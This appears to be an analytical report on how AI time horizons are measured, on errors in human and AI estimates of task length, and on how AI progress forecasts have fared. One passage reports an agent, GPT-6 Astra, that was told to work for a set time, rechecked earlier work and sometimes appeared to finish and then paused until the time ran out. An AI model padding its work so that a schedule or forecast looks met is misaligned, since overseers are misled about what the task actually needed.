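Cost is an obstacle to timing people on long tasks. In the original study, people succeeded about half the time on the longer tasks. At that rate, getting four successes on a 40-hour task would take about eight attempts, or about 320 hours of paid work if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. Eight such tasks would take about as many hours as all the baselines in the original study combined.

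METR's horizon estimates for the strongest models became very uncertain as it ran out of tasks that those models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Until it updated its tasks, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and the agents' attempts, but it treats the length of each task as exact, so the intervals don't account for any errors in the human times.

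METR published new tasks and results in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers difficulty estimation and baselining in one appendix. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

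A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is about half the original estimate of seven months, but the two estimates cover different periods. The Time Horizon 1.1 data already gave doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The length of such a task in hours is harder to define because people may disagree about when the work is good enough to stop.

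### Estimates checked against the clock

Few benchmarks publish both estimated and measured task lengths. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares six benchmarks of long tasks and lists both figures for only two, APEX-Agents and its own.

FrontierFinance has 25 tasks in which an expert or an AI agent builds a financial model, usually a large spreadsheet that projects a company's results or values a deal. The average estimated time per task was 12.5 hours. Human experts completed ten of the tasks, taking 18.3 hours on average. The ten include two of each of the benchmark's five task types, so both averages cover the same mix of work.

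| Type of financial model | Estimated hours | Actual hours, two tasks | Actual ÷ middle of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | 13–16 | 35 and 35 | 2.4 |
| Leveraged buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 | 1.5 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 20 and 17 | 1.3 |
| Discounted cash flow | 8–10 | 11 and 11 | 1.2 |
| Lender | 10–12 | 7.5 and 6.5 | 0.6 |

The overall overrun ratio is about 1.5. The three-statement models account for about two-thirds of the extra hours, and without them the ratio is 1.2. None of the ten actual times fell inside the estimated range for its type. The ranges were clearly too narrow, although they are not formal prediction intervals because they had no stated probability.

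The two tasks of each type took similar times, so the errors seem to come from something the pair shared, such as the type of work or the person doing it. The data are therefore closer to five independent checks than to ten.

Graders gave the experts' work an average score of 77% and judged that one of the ten models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. A fully correct model would have taken longer than 18.3 hours.

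APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 professional tasks, had a smaller error in the opposite direction. On the sample of tasks that experts timed, they had estimated 1.70 hours and the work took 1.37, which is 19% less time than expected (an overrun ratio of 0.81). Krumdick and colleagues list 1.8 hours estimated and 1.4 hours actual, a 22% difference, but their 1.8 is an average over the whole benchmark, not just the timed sample.

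These experts overestimated tasks of one or two hours and underestimated tasks of one or two days. Forsyth and Burt similarly found that underestimates were more common among longer tasks. Two benchmarks from different fields are weak evidence of a general rule, and in both, some estimates for single tasks were further off than the average suggests. Still, both sets of estimates were closer on average than the Waterloo students' predictions for their theses, perhaps because the experts predicted only hours of work, not a completion date.

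### Whose hours count

The measured time for a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had two groups fix a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, so an issue that takes a maintainer half an hour would take a contractor between 2.5 and 9 hours.

AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Like the contractors, the agents didn't know the code's history. METR advises readers to treat a two-hour task in its benchmark as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, and says that its times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need.

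A team planning its own work should therefore be careful with the headline figure. If the gap on METR's issues applied everywhere, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to between 2 and 8 hours of work by the people who know the project best. The gap is probably smaller for long tasks, since a contractor has to learn the code only once, and that takes up a smaller share of a week than of an afternoon.

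The gap between maintainers' and contractors' times may also be smaller for technical blockers. The Marin engineers knew their training code well but didn't know what was causing the loss spikes, so a contractor might have needed less than five times as long as they did. Nobody has measured this.

### How a constant error shifts a forecast

If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every agent's true horizon is also 2.3 times as long, because the formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. On a logarithmic plot, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same.

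ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by this factor of 2.3 in either direction. The effect on a forecast date is the number of doublings in the error, multiplied by the doubling time:

log₂(2.3) × 3.6 months = 1.2 × 3.6 months ≈ 4.3 months

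Agents will reach a given horizon 4.3 months earlier than forecast if the tasks are longer than METR estimates, and 4.3 months later if they are shorter. The same error would shift the date by 8.4 months with the original seven-month doubling time, because errors in task length shift the date less when progress is faster.

Other choices about how to measure task length can be converted in the same way:

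| Change to the method | Effect on horizons | Shift in date at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Use ordinary averages instead of geometric means | about 25% longer | 1.2 months earlier |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | 1.3–2.0 months earlier |
| Correct a systematic error of 2.3 times | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.3 months earlier or later |
| Count maintainers' hours instead of contractors' | 5–18 times shorter | 8–15 months later |

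The figure in the last row is probably too large for long tasks, because it assumes that the gap on METR's own issues applies to every task. The statistical fitting matters little by comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about 1.2 months.

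The 28–47% figure for failed attempts is ErnestScribbler's estimate. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That justifies excluding someone who misread the instructions, but an attempt abandoned because the task was too hard is a censored observation, and excluding it makes the task look shorter than it is, as with Raff's failed replications.

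Random errors in task times matter much less than systematic ones. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in each task's human time, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors partly cancel out over more than 200 tasks, unlike a tendency to underestimate nearly all the long ones.

### How a growing error changes the trend

An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time itself. Suppose the horizon on METR's scale goes from 1 hour to 100 hours. That is 6.6 doublings, which take about 24 months at 3.6 months each. Suppose also that METR is right about the 1-hour tasks but may be wrong about the 100-hour ones:

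| True length of a "100-hour" task | Doublings in 24 months | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5.6 | 4.2 months |
| 100 hours | 6.6 | 3.6 months |
| 200 hours | 7.6 | 3.1 months |

The gap between the top and bottom rows widens as forecasts extend further ahead. Another ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 42 months in the top row and 31 in the bottom row. Timeline models that extrapolate the trend to automated AI research are sensitive to such errors.

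METR argues that errors of this kind would barely affect its long-run trend, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. That range contains 13.3 doublings, so getting the longest tasks wrong by a factor of two would add or remove only one doubling and change the doubling time by about 7–8%. ErnestScribbler likewise found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis.

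The argument is weaker for the recent trend. The horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour) and Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours). If tasks estimated at 12 hours really take 24, the doubling time over that period was 22% shorter than it seemed, and if they take 6, it was 39% longer. METR makes the same point in its note about 2025, when progress seemed to speed up. Most of the longer tasks had no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration.

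The comparisons from finance and other professional work suggest how large the effect could be. The average estimate was 1.70 hours on the APEX-Agents sample and 12.5 hours on FrontierFinance, an increase by a factor of 7.4. The average actual time increased by a factor of 13.4, from 1.37 to 18.3 hours. If METR's estimates were distorted in the same way across the whole range, the true doubling time would be about 2.8 months instead of 3.6. This is only an illustration, because it relies on averages from only two benchmarks and METR has measured completion times for most of its shorter tasks.

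SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects, may be a real example of a growing error in time estimates. People estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Using those estimates, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would take, particularly on the easier issues. That would make earlier models' horizons look too short and progress look too fast.

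But errors in the estimates probably don't explain the whole difference. For errors alone to halve the doubling time, the estimates would have to increase about a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in contractors' time. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, and agents may have improved faster on one of them.

Measured times can also have an error that grows with task difficulty. If only the strongest people finish the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks come from faster workers than the times for easy tasks. The hardest tasks then look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

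The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the human times for 26 others. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is enough to change the trend even if every human time is right.

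More human baselines for long tasks would help more than extra attempts at short ones, because a systematic error could go unnoticed in the long tasks. Asking AI systems to estimate task lengths would be cheaper, but researchers would still need human times to check the estimates. Timing people on even a random sample of the week-long tasks would show whether the estimates are generally too high or too low.

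### Length and difficulty

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for short and long tasks. They fitted one curve for all 26 models in their data and let only ability vary between models. They then checked how well the fit predicted results they had held back.

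The new fit predicted those results better than the straight line did. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but a 30-minute task was barely harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes was between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in measured horizon.

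Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes a given number of doublings harder to interpret, particularly for models from 2023 and 2024.

The curve is also a weak check on the estimated lengths. If researchers badly underestimated how long the longest tasks take, those tasks would be harder for AI than expected from their stated lengths, and the curve should get steeper where estimates replace measurements. Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve is close to a straight line above 30 minutes. But only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and nobody knows what the curve would look like with perfect human times.

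The time a task takes people also leaves out much of what makes it hard for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But agents had improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

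Technical blockers are usually messy in this sense. METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which is close to what the Marin team faced. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and, except for the newer open-ended ones, an automatic way to check the answer. A 40-hour benchmark task and a blocker that takes a team 40 hours may therefore be very different problems for an AI agent, even if both times are accurate.

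## AI systems estimating how long tasks take

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR has mostly relied on estimates for them. Researchers increasingly ask AI models to estimate how long a task would take a person, and errors in these estimates distort measurements of AI progress. AI agents also need to predict their own running time when they plan work, and errors in those predictions disrupt schedules. Both kinds of estimate provide some information, but they are often too high, sometimes several times over.

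### Predicting how long people take

The best check against recorded times is in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated how long the task in each of 100,000 conversations would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. If the estimate without AI is twice as long as it should be, the apparent speed-up doubles too, so Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the time taken. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken.

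| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as "only slightly worse" than the developers'. That fits the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the tasks. The gap is wider on the logarithmic scale, where the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for about 21%. Developers may have widened that gap by logging whatever they had estimated, as probably happened at SiP, which would make their correlation too high.

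Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, as even the best forecaster does with weak information. On a log scale, the correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.46. At that correlation, an ideal forecaster would predict only about 1.6 times the typical time for a task that took ten times the typical time.

Overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones is reasonable for scheduling a single task, but it distorts measured trends when the estimates serve as labels in a benchmark. If a model labelled 1-hour tasks as 2 hours and 100-hour tasks as 50 hours, a true doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks AI systems can complete would look like about 5 months.

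### Estimates without recorded times

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies a similar method to 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff actually spent gave speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound.

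METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 estimates by its staff. The log correlation was 0.83, and the two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other. METR notes that this correlation is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test. But Anthropic's test compared estimates with recorded times, while METR's compared them with other people's estimates, so a model could match those perfectly and still share all their errors.

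GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than the staff did. Several staff members guessed each day how much Claude Code had sped them up, and all their guesses were below the speed-up calculated from GPT-5's estimates. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much time AI saved them, so the true speed-ups may be even lower than the staff guessed.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, since they learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how many hours each of 7,524 pull requests (proposed code changes) would take unaided. OpenAI had accepted all of these requests into its coding tool Codex. The models ranked the requests in nearly the same order, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

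Such differences in scale matter for Epoch AI's main result. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, core contributors produced work that the models estimated would take more than 24 hours without AI. If the estimates are double the true times, some of those days contain little more than 12 hours of work, which a person could do without AI. The rise from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 is stronger evidence of a speed-up, because a constant bias would affect both quarters. The bias may not be constant, though, if AI writes longer code than an engineer would have written by hand.

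The test closest to research used WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator asked four models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on each problem. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator had estimated the times for three of the problems before seeing the models' answers. The models' estimates were about 3 times as long as the creator's for the lowest score and 8 times as long for the highest.

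Nobody timed a person on these problems, so the comparison is between two sets of guesses. People often underestimate long tasks, and the creator may have done so here. But the creator also plausibly explained the gap by saying that someone with weeks to spend could find a shortcut, such as labelling the data by hand. A model that estimates only the standard approach will miss such shortcuts. For a technical blocker, the model's estimate could be too high for this reason, or too low because the standard approach might fail.

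The choice of estimates affected the length of the time horizons far more than how fast they grew. Adjusting the models' estimates to match the creator's made the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter, while the doubling time rose from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlapped widely.

None of these studies shows models beating experts at predicting how long research will take. Developers estimated task times better than Claude on software tasks with recorded times, and WeirdML has no recorded times. A proper test would have researchers and models forecast the same projects, then compare both sets of forecasts with the hours the projects took.

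### Inferring human time from models' successes

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, inferred human time from which models solve which tasks, without asking anyone for an estimate. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- p is the chance that a model solves the task.
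- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty.
- a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.

The fit gives each task a difficulty, b, which has no units. To convert b into hours, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between b and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about 11.5 hours.

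Liu and colleagues tested BRIDGE on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, by comparing its predictions with how long it took people to first solve each problem. About 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got the rough order right but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE also did better than asking the two models directly, because their estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks.

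The Cybench test left out every problem that no model had solved. If every model fails a problem, the results show only that it is too hard for them, much as a censored observation gives only a minimum time. The same limit applies to open research blockers that models cannot yet solve, so BRIDGE is least useful for the blockers that planners most need estimates for.

BRIDGE also assumes that tasks which are hard for models are slow for people. An agent may easily complete a week's worth of routine coding, which BRIDGE would then label a short task. There are signs of this problem in the WeirdML results. When the estimated human time was the same, models did worse at reaching high scores, which may need an insight, than at reaching low ones. BRIDGE's doubling time of about six months is close to METR's original estimate, but the two estimates are not fully independent because BRIDGE takes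 its time scale from METR's tasks.

### Agents predicting their own running time

A model has little direct information about its own speed. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, most of which lasted between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The other two, both small open models, had median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

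Garikaparthi suggests that the OpenAI models predict that work they finish in seconds will take about as long as it would take a person. The evidence is indirect. When GPT-5 reasoned for longer before answering, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, apparently because the work took longer and so came closer to the estimates.

GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task finished first. But Garikaparthi chose those pairs to mislead the models, and in several the times differed by less than a second. The models were nearly always right on random pairs.

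*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on longer tasks, using 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks in areas including software engineering, computer use and automated research. Each agent predicted how long a task would take it, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, in minutes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
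| Median actual time, in minutes | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average forecast ÷ actual (geometric mean) | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical error in either direction, as a factor | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

These agents overestimated how long they would take, while the Waterloo students underestimated. Most of Sol's extra error is bias. If the errors are log-normal, dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would cut its typical error to a factor of about 2.6, but a similar correction would barely help the other two agents. The figures imply a σ of about 1.2 for all three agents, compared with 0.7 for SiP's developers. However, the agents forecast a much more varied set of tasks and did each one only once.

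The error changed little with task length. When a task ran ten times as long, Fable and Sol forecast about eight times as long, so their overestimate shrank slightly on longer tasks. Astra forecast about 13 times as long. Only Fable's trend differed significantly from proportional scaling, and the difference was barely significant. Since the median task ran for 6 to 13 minutes, the results are a poor guide to runs that last for days.

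An agent's forecasts can look accurate on average even when they contain little information. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about 90 minutes for most programs they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes.

In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents simply give the time a human would need. Across 4,100 sessions, they varied whether they asked how long a task would take the agent itself, another AI agent or a skilled professional. Fable 5's estimates for professionals were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. So the agents do not just repeat a human figure, although they might start from one and shorten it.

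On short tasks, neither agent predicted that it would be faster than a person, but on long tasks both predicted that they would be about ten times as fast. Agents may therefore rely on human durations mainly when estimating short tasks, which would fit Garikaparthi's results.

Agents can also meet a schedule without predicting it well. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Astra to work for a set time, it typically finished within a factor of 1.18 of the requested time. It usually spent the time working, but not always on new work. Of 158 runs with classifiable transcripts, Astra rechecked earlier work in 74 and, in 14, appeared to finish and then paused until the time was up. If a team gives an agent as much time as the agent forecast, the forecast may come true whether or not the task needed that long.

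### Calibrating with known examples

If a model consistently overestimates or underestimates how long tasks take, an analyst can measure the bias on tasks whose times are known and rescale later estimates. The analyst can also show the model those examples so that it can adjust its own estimates.

Showing AI systems examples has had mixed results. In Anthropic's test, ten examples barely changed the correlations between Claude's estimates and the actual times. But halving every estimate would also leave the correlations unchanged, so they can't be used to tell whether the examples reduced the bias. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3. However, the tasks before and after were different, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

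Tuning a system on more data may work better. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports a log correlation of 0.74 for a tuned system that estimates the engineering hours saved by the company's agent, Devin. A correlation does not show whether the estimates are too high, which matters because Cognition sells Devin.

Calibration becomes much less reliable for tasks longer than any of the examples. Suppose an analyst has ten examples that the model estimated at between one and eight hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The analyst fits a straight line to the natural logarithms of the estimated and actual times, and the points scatter around the line with σ = 0.7. For a task estimated at 3 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the typical actual time extends by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. At 100 hours the factor is about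 16, even if the straight line still holds for tasks that long.

Dividing AI time estimates by a single number may not be the right way to correct them. On WeirdML, dividing every model's estimate by three would remove the gap with the creator's estimate for the lowest score, but leave estimates for the highest score about 2.7 times as long as the creator's. Long tasks may also involve a different kind of work from the examples, such as clearing a blocker with an unknown cause.

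The examples also usually leave out abandoned tasks, so a model calibrated on these examples may underestimate how long blockers take to clear.

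## AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast

Theses and many large software projects took longer than predicted. Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in the other direction, and some milestones arrived in less than half the expected time. This is partly because a project runs late if any essential step goes wrong, whereas a field reaches a milestone as soon as one group succeeds. Forecasters also underestimated how fast progress was accelerating.

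### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon of any AI agent at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The best agent then had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that their horizon would be over 100 hours.

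METR's November figure of about a working week is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, so the January forecast was too low, but not wildly so. The error looks larger when measured by arrival date than by task length. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would have passed 24 hours around June, after about 5 months instead of 11.5, an overrun ratio of roughly 0.4. The March guess may turn out slightly too high, since the same growth rate after GPT-6 Astra's release in early September would bring the best agents to about 85 hours by the end of December. These comparisons are rough because METR also changed its tasks during the year.

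Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including several that Todd had made for an expert panel in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
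| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most on both tests. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Expertise may not help on every subject, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate, but those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics.

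The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years later, when the forecast had implied about 29. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent forecast for an easier milestone. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that implies about a 5% chance by September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

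Forecasts made a year earlier for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
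| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, which helped some respondents. The revenue forecast missed partly because its starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would still have led to a forecast of about $19 billion at most.

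These respondents predicted a higher FrontierMath score for 2025 than Todd later predicted for 2026. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. How early a milestone seems therefore depends heavily on whose forecast is used.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Some forecasters expected milestones too early. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments that agents would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Horizons did grow faster that year, doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but without the expected jump. The best agent had a horizon of about five hours that November, and Opus 4.6 did not pass eight hours until February 2026.

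AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 isn't due yet, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance.

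Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic. Events they expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months, or one to three times as long. This is consistent with the planning fallacy affecting them too, since they were often predicting their own companies' work.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI says it met one of its own dates. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "plausible" in October 2025 that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. Altman gave March 2028 as the date for a "legitimate AI researcher". In McConnell's terms, these dates are closer to targets than estimates because OpenAI attached no probability to them.

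OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. No outside body checked the claim. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and graded the result.

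The definition had also shifted. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the original goal as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. In March 2026, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* reported that OpenAI was aiming for an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks of a few days. So the length of the tasks was public six months before the deadline, but by September the intern worked "under human direction".

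That change matters because the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly describes this as the time the agents took. The tasks that needed intervention count as successes for an intern under human direction, but arguably wouldn't for an autonomous one. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. If a model also estimated the human times, and overestimated them as models often do, the agents would look more capable than they were.

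The intern is good evidence that a lab can meet a target date when it defines success itself, but weaker evidence that it can predict when it will clear a particular technical blocker.

### One team and many teams

Suppose ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of clearing a blocker this year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If each team's chance stays at 10% a year, a team has these prospects compared with the field:

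| | One team | First of ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within a year | 10% | 65% |
| Median time | 6.6 years | 8 months |
| Chance of success within three years | 27% | 96% |

If every team predicts that it will reach a milestone in three years, nearly three-quarters of them will be late. With the same teams working at the same speeds, a three-year forecast for the whole field will almost certainly be too long, because the field reaches the milestone as soon as one team does.

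Kahneman and Tversky use the same arithmetic to explain delays, which they attribute to planners overlooking how ten small risks add up. A forecaster who finds that no single team is likely to succeed soon can similarly overlook how the teams' small chances add up to a larger chance that at least one will.

Real teams are less independent than this. They read the same papers and buy similar chips, and an idea that fails for one will often fail for the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods cannot clear the blocker, and that if they can, each team has a 20% chance of succeeding this year. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65% to 45%.

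The number of teams explains how projects can run late while milestones arrive early, but it does not explain the forecasting errors well. Forecasters were asked to predict the best score from any lab, and they knew that several labs were competing. They also badly underestimated revenue in both 2025 and 2026, even though revenue does not depend only on the first team to succeed.

### Growing resources

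AI labs have been adding money, computing power and AI assistance, whereas a student's capacity stays roughly the same from the start of a thesis to the end. If a milestone needs ten years of work at the current pace, but the pace rises by 50% a year, the field will reach it in about four years. A forecaster who assumes a constant pace will overestimate the time by a factor of about 2.5.

*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and links the change to growing spending on reinforcement learning. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that spending made up a sizable share of the total and could no longer grow so fast. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

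Todd's explanation of the errors fits this. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between it and the slower one. Todd also expected test scores to keep rising by a similar number of points. At low scores, though, a doubling from 2% to 4% suggests a later doubling from 10% to 20% more strongly than a two-point rise from 10% to 12%. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd forecast more accurately.

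AI assistance may have sped up progress, but it is hard to measure by how much. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but AI assistance doesn't explain the whole increase, because much more computing power was also available. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks that agents cannot do will take up more of researchers' time.

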